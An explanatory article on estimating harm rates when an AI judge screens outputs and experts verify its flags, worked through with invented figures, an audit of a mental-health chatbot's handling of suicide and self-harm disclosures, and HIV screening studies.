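# Expert review of every AI-judge flag: what it fixes in a harm-rate estimate and what it leaves open

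## What checking every flag removes from the estimate, and what remains

An AI judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model that evaluates the output of another AI system. Researchers use such judges because expert review is slow and expensive, which matters most when harm is rare. If a chatbot does harm in one conversation out of 2,000, a clinician who reads 1,000 random conversations will, more often than not, find no harmful ones, whereas a judge can screen 100,000. Judges make mistakes, so evaluators often have the judge screen every conversation and experts then review the ones it flags as harmful. Medical screening has long worked in much the same way. Walter (1999) observed in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who have already tested positive.

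The harm rate, which epidemiologists call prevalence, is the share of all items that are truly harmful. Having experts check every flag removes all of the judge's false alarms from the estimate of this rate. But it doesn't find the harmful items the judge missed, and when harm is rare, the possible error from those misses can be several times larger than the harm rate the experts confirmed.

### Verdict against truth

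A *flag* is the judge's verdict that an item is harmful. Flagged items make up the flagged set, and all others form the *unflagged pool*. An *adjudication* is an expert's decision on whether a flagged item is harmful. The table below compares the judge's verdicts with the truth for an invented collection of 100,000 model outputs, 50 of which are harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
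|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 40 | about 500 | about 540 |
| Judge passes | 10 | about 99,450 | about 99,460 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

These figures follow from two properties of the judge. Its *sensitivity*, the share of truly harmful items that it flags, is 80%, so it catches 40 of the 50 harmful outputs. Its *specificity*, the share of truly harmless items that it passes, is 99.5%, so it wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless outputs, or about 500. *Precision*, the share of flags that experts confirm, is 40 in 540, or 7.4%. Precision is low mostly because the harm is rare. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to one, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces more than twelve false alarms for every true hit.

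Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, so computing them requires knowing the truth about items in both rows. Experts who check flags see only the top row. They learn how its 540 items split into 40 and 500, but however carefully they read, they learn nothing about how the bottom row splits.

### Three rates that all pass for a "miss rate"

The judge in the example missed ten harmful outputs. Papers turn a count like this into a rate by dividing it by different totals:

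- Ten out of the 50 harmful outputs is 20%. This is one minus sensitivity, the *false-negative rate* in the strict sense.
- Ten out of the 99,460 unflagged outputs is about 0.01%. This is the *false omission rate*, the share of the unflagged pool that is truly harmful.
- Ten out of all 100,000 outputs is 0.01%. This is the number of missed harms per item screened.

The false omission rate and the missed harms per item are nearly equal here because the judge flags so few items. If it flagged half of all items, the false omission rate would be twice the missed harms per item. Both are about 2,000 times smaller than the false-negative rate, so a reader who mistakes either for the false-negative rate will be wrong by that factor.

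The reference entry *False Negative Rate* defines the term as one minus sensitivity, which is the meaning to use here. But StatsDirect's *Screening Test Errors*, a help page for a statistics package, defines it as one minus the negative predictive value, which is the false omission rate. The page's example is a test with 95.1% sensitivity and a 1.1% false-alarm rate, for a disease that affects one person in 100. For that test, one minus sensitivity is 4.9%, while the false omission rate is about 0.05%.

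*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Its passage on the false-negative rate uses three different denominators: 3 failures among 800 flagged conversations (0.38%), the same 3 among all 20,000 (0.015%), and none in a random sample of 600 (at most 0.50%). A failure here is a conversation in which the chatbot offered no crisis resources, which is different from a harm that the judge overlooked.

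Lawyers had the same problem when software began to sort documents for litigation. Grossman and Cormack (2013) wrote *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* for this field, where one term could have several meanings. Lawyers call the false omission rate *elusion*. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the documentation for a document-review product, defines it as the percentage of uncoded documents predicted to be non-relevant that are actually relevant.

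A judge can have a tiny false omission rate and still be useless. If a judge flagged nothing in the example collection, its false omission rate would be 50 in 100,000, or 0.05%, but it would have missed every harm. In *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, the e-discovery association ACEDS similarly warns that a sample of the unread documents alone can overestimate recall, which is the lawyers' word for sensitivity.

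### Correcting the flag rate without checking the flags

Before any expert reads anything, the evaluator has only the flag rate: 540 in 100,000, or 0.54%. The true harm rate is 0.05%, so the flag rate is nearly eleven times too high. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence, and worked out an adjustment that now carries their names. Write π for the harm rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Harmful items produce flags at the rate Se and harmless items at the rate 1 − Sp, so the expected flag rate p is

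p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the example, this is (0.0054 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.0004 / 0.795, which gives the true rate of 0.05%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for AI judges and also show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Sp − Se) and too low when it is above that point. For the judge in the example, that point is 2.4%, so any harm rarer than that will look more common than it is.

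The correction works perfectly when the evaluator knows both properties of the judge exactly, but no evaluator does. In the next table, the number of flags stays at 540 while the evaluator's beliefs about the judge vary.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.5% (both correct) | 0.05% |
| 70% | 99.5% | 0.058% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.045% |
| 80% | 99.3% | −0.20% |
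| 80% | 99.7% | 0.30% |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity hardly changes the estimate, but an error of 0.2 points in specificity gives either an impossible negative rate or one six times the true rate. This is because the numerator subtracts a false-alarm rate of 0.50% from a flag rate of 0.54%, leaving only 0.04 points, a fifth of the error in specificity. If π is the harm rate and J is Se + Sp − 1, a small error in specificity moves the estimate by (1 − π)/J times the size of the error, and a small error in sensitivity moves it by π/J times the size of the error. At a harm rate of 0.05%, an error in specificity therefore moves the estimate about 2,000 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

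A larger calibration set, meaning a set of items with expert labels, would give a more precise estimate of the specificity, but the number of labels needed grows quickly. Estimating a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.2 percentage points either way at 95% confidence takes about 4,800 harmless items with expert labels, and the table shows that this precision helps little. Estimating it to within 0.02 points takes about 480,000, nearly five times the whole collection.

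*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with a much more common condition. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By the paper's variance formula, about four fifths of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Almost none comes from the sensitivity.

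As Edwards and colleagues explain, a negative estimate means that one of the assumptions is wrong, because no true rate could have produced the observed data with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Researchers commonly replace negative values with zero, which hides this warning. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar, does this whenever the flag rate falls below 3.2%, the false-alarm rate estimated from three errors among 94 dissimilar pairs. Replacing negative values with zero can also bias the estimate upward. In 10,000 simulations of antibody surveys, Rosin and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, found the corrected rate too high when true prevalence was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or less. Most of the bias disappeared when they let the estimate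 go below zero.

This difficulty arises when the condition is rare. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security vulnerabilities in the "skills" that extend AI agents, applies the same formula with a specificity of only 94.2%, and the estimate moves from 26.1% to 26.5%. An error of 0.2 points in specificity would shift that result by about 0.2 points, which is negligible next to 26.5%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for documented pregnancies, reports that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. It therefore applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports where the apparent rate is about a thousand times higher.

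A judge's specificity can also change with the material it scores. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on new material if the judge's errors depend only on whether an item is truly positive or negative. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how stable a judge's errors are, using a measure called J that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's. Using the calibration from one model to correct the other's score could reverse which model came out ahead.

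In another method, prediction-powered inference, experts label a random subset and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that subset from the flag rate, without using sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method gives a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. It is still too imprecise for the example, where the rate is 0.05%. With 1,000 expert labels, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points, and false alarms account for 98% of the variance that the labels contribute. A tuned version reduces the standard error to about 0.07 points, which is still larger than the rate.

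### What the experts' count settles

If experts read all 540 flags, they confirm 40 and dismiss 500. The estimate then no longer depends on the judge's specificity, because the experts have counted the false flags. A judge with lower specificity would take up more expert time but would not bias the estimate.

Chen and colleagues' analysis rests on an identity that makes the change plain. The harm rate is an average of the true rates among flagged and unflagged items:

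harm rate = (share flagged × precision) + (share unflagged × false omission rate).

Checking every flag fixes the first product at exactly 40 in 100,000, but the second remains unknown. The total number of harms is H + M, where H is the number of confirmed harms and M is the number of misses. From the flags, we know only that M cannot be negative, so the harm rate is at least 0.04%.

An upper bound also requires information from outside the flagged set. One source is the judge's sensitivity, if it is known from elsewhere. At a sensitivity of 80%, 40 confirmed harms imply 40/0.8, or 50 in all. HIV programmes that verify only positive tests use the same reasoning. The other source is a random sample of the unflagged pool, which experts read the same way they read the flags.

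Suppose they read n such items and find no harm. If a share q of the pool were harmful, the chance of drawing n harmless items in a row would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, which will be u from here on, is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. Any larger share would make a clean sample too surprising. Solving (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the exact form

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so for samples of more than about 30 items u is very nearly 3/n, an approximation called the *rule of three*. For n = 1,000, the exact value is 0.299% and the rule gives 0.3%. Drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature back to 1975. An evaluator can choose a different confidence level by replacing 0.05. At 99% confidence,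 for example, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this flexibility for small safety studies.

If the sample contains any harmful items, the rule no longer applies, and the evaluator needs the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, describes this bound for rare adverse outcomes when the sample is a small part of the population. Finding one harmful item among 1,000 raises u from 0.30% to about 0.47%.

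The bound on the whole collection follows directly. Let N be the number of all items and F the number of flags. The unflagged pool holds N − F items, so with 95% confidence it hides at most (N − F) × u harms. Adding the confirmed harms and dividing by N gives

upper bound on the harm rate = (H + (N − F) × u) / N.

In the example, a sample of 1,000 clean items from the pool is consistent with up to 99,460 × 0.00299 misses, or about 298. Adding the 40 harms that the experts confirmed gives an upper bound of 338, or 0.34%, when 50 exist. Almost nine tenths of that bound is harms that may not exist. Lawyers do a similar calculation when they report how much relevant material a search may have missed. In a worked example from ACEDS, attorneys have found 4,000 relevant documents, and a sample of 383 unread ones contains 5 more. The interval for the share of unread documents that are relevant is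 0.4% to 3%, or another 400 to 3,000 documents.

A better judge does not meaningfully lower the bound. If specificity rose to 99.9%, the experts would have only 140 flags to read, but the bound would stay within a harm or two of 338. If sensitivity rose to 100%, so that the judge missed nothing, the bound would rise to 348, because the experts would confirm ten more harms and the clean sample would leave as much room for misses as before. Only a larger sample lowers the bound. The last column below gives the chance that a sample of each size contains none of the pool's ten actual misses.

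| Clean sample from the pool | u | Possible misses | Bound on all harms | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 988 | 1,028 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 298 | 338 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 99 | 139 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 | 70 | 35% |

Finding no harms in a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs is therefore only weak evidence that the judge missed few. This would happen nine times in ten with this judge, and about six times in ten with a judge that had missed all 50 harms. To get close to the true harm rate, the experts would have to read thousands of unflagged outputs, far more than the 540 flagged ones, and someone has to decide how to divide their time between the two groups.

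### When the bound holds

The formula assumes the experts' decisions are correct. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption for their correction, and Relativity's *Project Validation statistics* warns users that the software does not check for human error. If an expert wrongly dismisses a flagged harm, H falls by one. Overlooking a harm in the sample of 1,000 has a much larger effect, because counting that harm would have added about 170 possible misses to the bound. Some clinical studies have measured how often experts err.

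The experts must also have read every flag. If they run out of time with 100 flags unread, H is no longer the full count, and a cautious evaluator would add all 100 to the bound as possible harms. The experts could instead estimate the harm among the unread flags from a random sample of the flags, but then H has a sampling error again. Setting aside flags that look obviously silly adds an untested filter to the procedure.

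The sample of the unflagged pool must be random. Experts may well find misses faster by searching items that the judge nearly flagged or conversations that contain worrying words, and any harm they find this way belongs in the count of confirmed harms. But if a targeted search finds no harm, that result doesn't support any value of u for the whole pool, because the misses may be among items that the judge came nowhere near flagging.

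### The audited outputs and future traffic

The bound of 338 applies only to these 100,000 outputs. The 40 confirmed harms among them are a direct count with no sampling error, so the entire 5% allowance for error can go to the sample of the unflagged pool.

A developer usually wants to know about next month's traffic too. For that purpose, the 100,000 outputs are a sample, and another 100,000 from the same source might have produced 30 confirmed harms, or 50. The confirmed count therefore needs its own upper bound, and either bound can fail. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances (Boole's inequality), however the two depend on each other. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence overall must therefore split the 5% chance of failure between the two bounds.

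If the 5% error allowance is split evenly, 40 confirmed harms in 100,000 outputs are compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 0.054%, and a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs with no harms found is compatible with a false omission rate of up to 0.37%. Together they give an upper bound of about 0.42% for future traffic, compared with 0.34% for the audited outputs. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sample, so giving it more of the allowance lowers the bound. With 0.5% for the confirmed count and 4.5% for the sample, the bound falls to about 0.37%. The evaluator should choose the split before seeing the results, because picking the one with the lowest bound afterwards would invalidate the guarantee.

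Both figures assume that future outputs come from the same source as the audited ones. Fiedler makes a similar point about his own results, which apply beyond his test questions only if we assume those questions represent a wider population. The assumption is a strong one for a deployed system. A new model version or a different mix of users can change the harm rate and the judge's sensitivity at once, and neither change would show up in the old sample of unflagged outputs.

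## A mental-health chatbot: 20,000 conversations screened for missed suicide risk

Ash is a chatbot that offers psychological support by text or voice. The New York company Slingshot AI launched it in July 2025 and had raised $93 million by then, according to Behavioral Health Business' *With $93M Raised, Slingshot Debuts AI-Powered Therapy Service* (2025). When a user reveals thoughts of suicide or self-harm, Ash should respond with crisis resources such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line. Stamatis and colleagues tried to measure how often it fails to do so.

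The researchers first ran four published safety tests on Ash and on general-purpose models. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the four, so those two tests could no longer distinguish safer models from less safe ones. Invented prompts also miss much of how people talk about self-harm. One Ash user, for example, had a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. The researchers therefore also audited real conversations, or sessions, drawing 10,000 at random from each of September and December 2025.

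### Which sessions the clinicians read

Ash can respond to risk in two ways. The chatbot can detect the risk and give the user a crisis line. A separate classifier monitors only the user's messages, and the app shows a banner with crisis resources when the classifier confirms a risk. The audit counts a session as a failure if the user expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and neither the chatbot nor the banner offered any resources.

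The judge is a third system. It reads both sides of the session, with summaries of the user's earlier sessions as background, and outputs 1 if the session warrants a flag for suicide or self-harm risk and 0 if it doesn't. Clinicians, not the judge, decide whether the risk was real and whether Ash responded to it. The researchers ran the judge four times on every session, which gives each session a score from 0 to 4.

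Clinicians then read only the sessions that the judge had flagged and the classifier had missed. Two psychologists read each one, and a third settled disagreements. They reviewed 276 of 576 flags in September and 68 of 224 in December, so "every flag" in this audit means 344 of the 800 flagged sessions. The other 456 had already triggered the banner, so they could not count as failures regardless of what Ash had written.

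The shortcut leaves two things unknown. One is how well Ash replied while the banner was on the screen, since the session counts as a success even if the reply was bad. The other is how many of the 456 sessions contained real risk. If all of them did, the 20,000 sessions would include at least 536 with real risk (these 456 and the 80 that clinicians confirmed), and a random 600 would contain about 16. Clinicians later read a random 600 and found only 6, a count that would have had less than a 1% chance of being that low. Either many of the classifier's detections were false alarms, or the clinicians who read the random sample missed some real risk.

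### Three failures in September, none in December

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flags | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier also detected risk (not read) | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Failures | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Precision among sessions read | 16% | 51% | 23% |

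All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting a person but did not recommend the 988 hotline until two sessions later. In the third, Ash talked the user out of self-harm without mentioning any resources, although the user had received some a week earlier and received them again three days later. That user left feedback saying the urge to cut had gone away.

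Stamatis and colleagues count all three as failures, though a lenient reader might excuse them. This is the right choice for an audit, because a company allowed to excuse awkward cases after seeing them can always reach a low number. The psychologists agreed with each other in 332 of 343 sessions, or 97%, though the batches add up to 344.

The drop from three failures to none is weak evidence that Ash improved. If each failure was equally likely to fall in either batch, all three would fall in the September batch by chance one time in eight.

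The researchers raised the threshold between the batches because the September rule produced more false flags than the clinicians could keep reading. They did not change the judge's prompt, its underlying model or the number of runs. The clinicians confirmed a risk in 45 of the 276 sessions they read in the first batch and in 35 of the 68 they read in the second. They therefore read three quarters fewer sessions in total, and about two per confirmed risk instead of six.

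Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because the December batch contained somewhat less for the judge to find. It had 224 sessions with at least three flags, compared with 258 in September. These precision figures cover only sessions that the classifier missed, and they measure how well the judge finds risk. The September review's precision for finding failures was 3 in 276, or about 1%.

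### The random sample of 600

The September and December reviews did not cover sessions that the judge passed. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, pointed this out in *Chatbot Safety* on the day Slingshot released the paper. He found the results reassuring but added that nobody knew what the judge had missed, so the reported figures were a lower bound. His column describes a comparison with three versions of ChatGPT and mentions no random sample. The revised paper compares Ash with six general-purpose models and includes a random sample.

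The researchers drew 600 of the 20,000 sessions at random and gave them to clinicians who did not know the judge's or the classifier's results. The clinicians recorded whether each session contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm and, if so, whether Ash had given crisis resources. They found 6 sessions with real risk, and Ash had given resources in all 6.

At the December threshold, the judge had flagged all six sessions with risk, so its measured sensitivity was 100%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54.1% to 100%. The judge had not flagged 589 of the 594 sessions without risk, a specificity of 99.2%. Six of its 11 flags in the sample were correct, a precision of 55%, close to the 51% in the December review.

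Clinicians found no failures in the sample of 600 sessions, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.50% of all sessions, or about 100 in 20,000. This bound does not depend on the judge or the classifier. Stamatis and colleagues call it free of assumptions, but it does assume that the clinicians recognised any failure they read. If they had missed one, the correct bound would be about 0.79%, or 158 sessions.

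A random sample of 600 sessions can also miss every failure by chance, and would do so about half the time if the 20,000 sessions contained 23 failures. The paper warns that some serious patterns may be too rare for the sample to detect.

### From three possible failures to a hundred

The paper's figures, expressed as numbers of sessions, are far apart.

| Basis of the figure | Failures in 20,000 | Share of sessions |
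|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' count among the flags | 3 | 0.015% |
| The same count, adjusted for a sensitivity of 54.1% | 5.5 | 0.028% |
| Upper bound from the random sample | about 100 | 0.50% |
| Upper bound from the flags and the sample together | about 102 | 0.51% |

The second row is what the paper calls a recall-adjusted estimate. It divides the three failures found by 54.1%, the lower end of the confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity.

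The last row adds the confirmed failures to the possible misses in the unflagged pool. The calculation is simplest with the December threshold applied to both batches. This gives 258 flags in September and 224 in December, 482 in all, and leaves 19,518 sessions unflagged. Of the 600 sessions in the random sample, 589 came from this unflagged pool and contained no failures, so the 95% upper bound on the pool's failure rate is 0.507%. That allows up to 99 missed failures, or 102 failures in total with the 3 confirmed ones.

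So reviewing the flags hardly changes the upper bound. The bound is two sessions higher than the one from the random sample alone, because the formula drops the 11 flagged sessions from the sample and adds the three known failures. A random sample of 1,200 with no failures would lower the bound to about 50 sessions.

The review of the flags shows that there were at least three failures. Without it, the audit would have found none. A random sample of 600 has only about a 9% chance of including any of these three sessions. The developer can also read the three conversations to see what went wrong, which it couldn't do with only a bound of 0.50%.

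The paper describes the 0.50% bound as the same order of magnitude as the 0.38% failure rate among flagged sessions. But the two percentages have different denominators, so the bound corresponds to 100 failures and the failure rate among flagged sessions to 3.

Neither percentage gives the risk to a user who needs help, because the denominator for that should be the sessions with real risk, which is how the paper's Methods define the main measure. Clinicians confirmed 80 such sessions and found 3 failures among them, or 3.8%. This figure is pessimistic because it leaves out every session in which the classifier's banner worked. The random sample has no failures among its 6 sessions with real risk, but so few cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

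### Would the judge notice a failure?

The estimate of 5.5 depends on the judge's sensitivity to failures, which nobody has measured. The six sessions behind the sensitivity figure all contained real risk, but Ash had handled every one correctly. They show that the judge can detect risk in sessions where Ash also detected it.

Suicide risk may be harder for the judge to detect in sessions where the product failed. The judge reads Ash's replies as well as the user's messages, so a reply that gives out a crisis line could alert it to talk of suicide or self-harm even if the user's own words were vague. Failed sessions by definition lack this sign. Vague wording is also a likely reason for the chatbot and the classifier to miss the risk, and it could mislead the judge too.

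However, two systems do not always fail on the same sessions. The classifier missed the user with the private code when the messages contained only symbols and colours, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. The judge also flagged all three known failures, two of them in all four runs and the third in three, although those sessions contained no crisis message to help it. But these failures are known only because the judge flagged them, so they cannot show what share of failures it catches.

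The next table shows how much the results depend on this unmeasured number. The last column gives the chance that the random sample of 600 would contain no failures.

| Judge's sensitivity to failures | Failures implied by 3 found | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 91% |
| 54.1% | 5.5 | 85% |
| 10% | 30 | 40% |
| 3% | 100 | 5% |

The random-sample audit could easily have produced the same results even if the judge had caught only one failure in ten, though nothing in the paper suggests that the judge is this poor.

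Even if the judge's sensitivity to failures were exactly 54.1%, 5.5 failures would be the best single estimate, not an upper bound, because the judge could have missed more than expected by chance. With 11 failures in the data, such a judge would catch three or fewer about 7% of the time, so 11 failures can't be ruled out at 95% confidence.

The researchers could test part of this without finding new failures, by using the 77 sessions in which clinicians confirmed the risk and Ash gave crisis resources. If they deleted Ash's crisis messages from these transcripts and ran the judge again, any drop in flags would show how much the judge had relied on those messages. This would remove the most obvious difference between these sessions and real failures, but it would not reproduce the vague language of real failures.

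The judge's prompt is another reason for caution. It instructs the judge not to flag self-harm when the user reports having past self-harm under control, is resisting an urge and has ways of coping, or discusses past urges but says they do not want to hurt themselves. All three known failures involved self-harm. One, in which the urge went away, came close to these exceptions, but the judge still flagged it. If clinicians would count other sessions like this as real risk, though, a judge that follows its prompt will miss them, and running it four times will not help.

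The prompt also includes a warning that false positives are "deeply harmful", because a user who isn't suicidal may find a crisis response distressing. That matters for a live banner, but in an audit of old conversations the user never learns of the flag, and a false alarm takes up only the clinicians' time. A prompt written for the audit alone could therefore set a lower threshold for flagging, though the clinicians already could not keep up with the flags they had.

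### The sessions just below the threshold

When the researchers raised the threshold, clinicians stopped reading sessions that the judge had flagged in only one or two runs. The September batch gives some idea of how many failures this change might have missed. None of its 318 such sessions (231 with one flag and 87 with two) was a failure. By the rule of three, the paper puts the failure rate in this group at no more than 0.94%.

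This is a useful check on the new threshold. If December also had 318 sessions with one or two flags, and they resembled those from September, a rate of 0.94% would mean at most three more failures. All three failures in September had at least three flags, so the December rule would have caught them too.

The paper's Methods section says clinicians reviewed this group, but they cannot have read all 318 sessions. They read only 276 sessions in September, and at least three of those, the failures, came from the group with more flags. At least 45 of the 318 therefore went unread, because the classifier had already detected a risk in them. The count of zero failures still stands, since these sessions had a banner and so were not failures by definition, but clinicians did not confirm this by reading them.

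The true number of unread sessions is probably higher. If the classifier missed the same share of high-scoring sessions in September as in December, about 78 of the 276 sessions clinicians read were high-scoring and about 198 had one or two flags. On the same assumption, clinicians would have confirmed risk in about 40 of the 78, leaving about 5 of the 45 confirmed cases among the sessions with one or two flags. Zero failures would then mostly reflect how little real risk these sessions contained. Five cases are too few to show how Ash responds when a user only hints at self-harm.

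The September group also gives no information about the sessions that the judge passed in all four runs, which make up about 18,900 of the 20,000 if December resembled September. Repeated runs help when the judge's verdict varies from run to run. If the judge cannot read a user's private code, or its prompt tells it to ignore a certain kind of session, it will probably make the same mistake four times and give the session a score of 0. The random sample is the only check on sessions with that score.

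### Whose conversations, and who checked them

All 20,000 sessions came from users who agreed to share their data for research. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from others in distress, trust in the product or how they use it. A user who is hiding suicidal thoughts might be less willing to share data, and might also express risk in ways that are harder to detect. The audit also excluded sessions with fewer than three messages. The bound of 0.50% therefore applies to the sessions of consenting users in two months, and extending it to all of Ash's users requires an assumption that cannot be tested with the audit's data.

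The paper also limits its claims to suicide and self-harm. Delusions, mania, eating disorders and substance use would each need their own judge prompt and clinician check, and the researchers have not done this work.

Offering crisis resources is only a rough stand-in for preventing harm. Insel writes that there is little evidence that showing people a hotline works. In the one study of uptake he cites, about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody verified how many called. Stamatis and colleagues warn against judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline number, since a good clinical response to someone describing past suicidal thoughts may not include one. The audit measures how reliably Ash provides resources, so a session that passes may still have gone badly for the user.

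The paper discloses that four of its six authors, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot, and that a fifth, Matteo Malgaroli of New York University, has received research funding from the company. Slingshot has an interest in a low failure rate, and the result depends on how clinicians read a few ambiguous conversations. If they had decided that "SH" did not refer to self-harm, for example, the count would have fallen from three to two. The transcripts contain sensitive disclosures and are not public, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the clinicians' decisions.

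## HIV screening that verifies only positive tests

The clinicians in the Ash audit read 600 random sessions, looking for failures the judge might have missed. HIV screening programmes rarely do anything similar. In Ontario, according to *Evaluating HIV Rapid/Point of Care Testing among Risk Factor Groups in Ontario*, a reactive result on a rapid test needs laboratory confirmation, but a non-reactive result is generally final. Definitive medical tests are often invasive and expensive, and Chu, Zhou and colleagues, in *On the estimation of disease prevalence by latent class models*, consider it generally unethical to give them to people who have screened negative.

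When only positive tests are verified, information about missed cases must come from elsewhere, usually from earlier studies of the first test. Thomas, Peskoe and Spiegelman (2018) showed how to use that information in *Prevalence estimation when disease status is verified only among test positives*. Their method assumes an imperfect first test with known sensitivity and specificity, followed by a gold-standard test for everyone who tests positive. The United Nations wanted 90% of people with HIV to know their status by 2020, and an estimate of prevalence among people eligible for screening shows how many more cases further screening might find.

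### With and without a count of the negatives

Thomas and colleagues consider two scenarios. The programme has a count of the people who tested negative in Scenario 1 but not in Scenario 2, and this determines how much the specificity still matters.

Suppose a programme tests N people, confirms H infections and finds W false alarms. With prevalence π, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, each person has the following chances:

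- confirmed infection: Se × π
- false alarm: (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)
- negative test: (1 − Se) × π + Sp × (1 − π)

A maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of π that makes the observed counts most probable. If the programme knows all three counts and lets the data determine the specificity, the estimate is

π = H / (N × Se).

If the programme fixes the specificity in advance, that value still affects the estimate very slightly, because the number of false alarms then gives a little information about how many uninfected people took the test. In the invented collection of 100,000 outputs, with 40 confirmed harms, 500 false alarms and a sensitivity of 80%, the estimate is 50 harms at the correct specificity of 99.5%, 50.03 at 99.3% and 49.98 at 99.7%. The same errors in specificity moved the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which uses only the flag rate, to harm rates of −0.20% and 0.30%.

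In Scenario 2 the false alarms have to replace the missing denominator. If the test wrongly flags 0.5% of uninfected people, 500 false alarms suggest that about 100,000 uninfected people took it. Dividing the first probability in the list by the second gives the odds of infection:

π / (1 − π) = (H / W) × (1 − Sp) / Se.

For the invented collection, this gives the correct rate of 0.05%. But assuming a specificity of 99.3% raises the estimate to 0.07%, and assuming 99.7% lowers it to 0.03%.

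The simulations by Thomas and colleagues fit this account. Scenario 1 consistently gave better estimates, and Scenario 2 was particularly sensitive to wrong values for the test's properties. The two performed about equally well when sensitivity and specificity were both below 90%. One likely reason is that a less specific test produces many false positives, so their number gives a more stable estimate of how many people took the test.

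Scenario 2 can produce a badly wrong estimate. *Another look at Emergency Department HIV screening in practice* lists two studies in Washington, DC, that together tested 4,046 people. Of these, 4,007 tested negative, 22 had confirmed infections, 4 had false positives, and 13 had reactive results that were left unresolved because the patients were lost to follow-up. Leaving out those 13 and assuming a sensitivity of 99%, the Scenario 1 estimate of prevalence is 0.55%. In Scenario 2, without the count of negatives and with a specificity of 96.9% borrowed from a Boston study in the same table, the estimate would have been 14.7%. Using the Boston specificity in Scenario 1 leaves the estimate at 0.55%.

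In the Washington data, missed infections matter far less than unresolved results. At a sensitivity of 99%, 22 confirmed infections imply about 0.2 missed ones. If all 13 patients with unresolved results were infected, the count would rise to 35.

An evaluator with an AI judge is normally in Scenario 1, because the number of outputs the judge screened is easy to log. A company that kept only the flagged conversations, perhaps for privacy reasons, would be in Scenario 2.

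### Confirmed harms divided by sensitivity

Multiplying the Scenario 1 estimate by N gives the total number of harms:

total harms = H / Se.

The table applies the formula to 40 confirmed harms. Its last column also allows for chance, since a judge that catches 80% of harms on average may catch fewer in a given collection. Assuming the judge catches or misses each harm independently, this column gives the largest total number of harms that would still produce 40 or fewer confirmed harms more than 5% of the time.

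| Known sensitivity | Estimated total | Estimated misses | 95% upper bound on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 42 | 2 | 45 |
| 80% | 50 | 10 | 57 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 97 |

Even the bound of 97 is far below the 338 that came from a clean sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs. However, the estimated total grows quickly as sensitivity falls, reaching 400 at a sensitivity of 10% and 4,000 at 1%. If the sensitivity could be anywhere down to zero, the formula gives no upper limit. The only limit is then the size of the collection, since all 99,460 unflagged outputs could be harmful.

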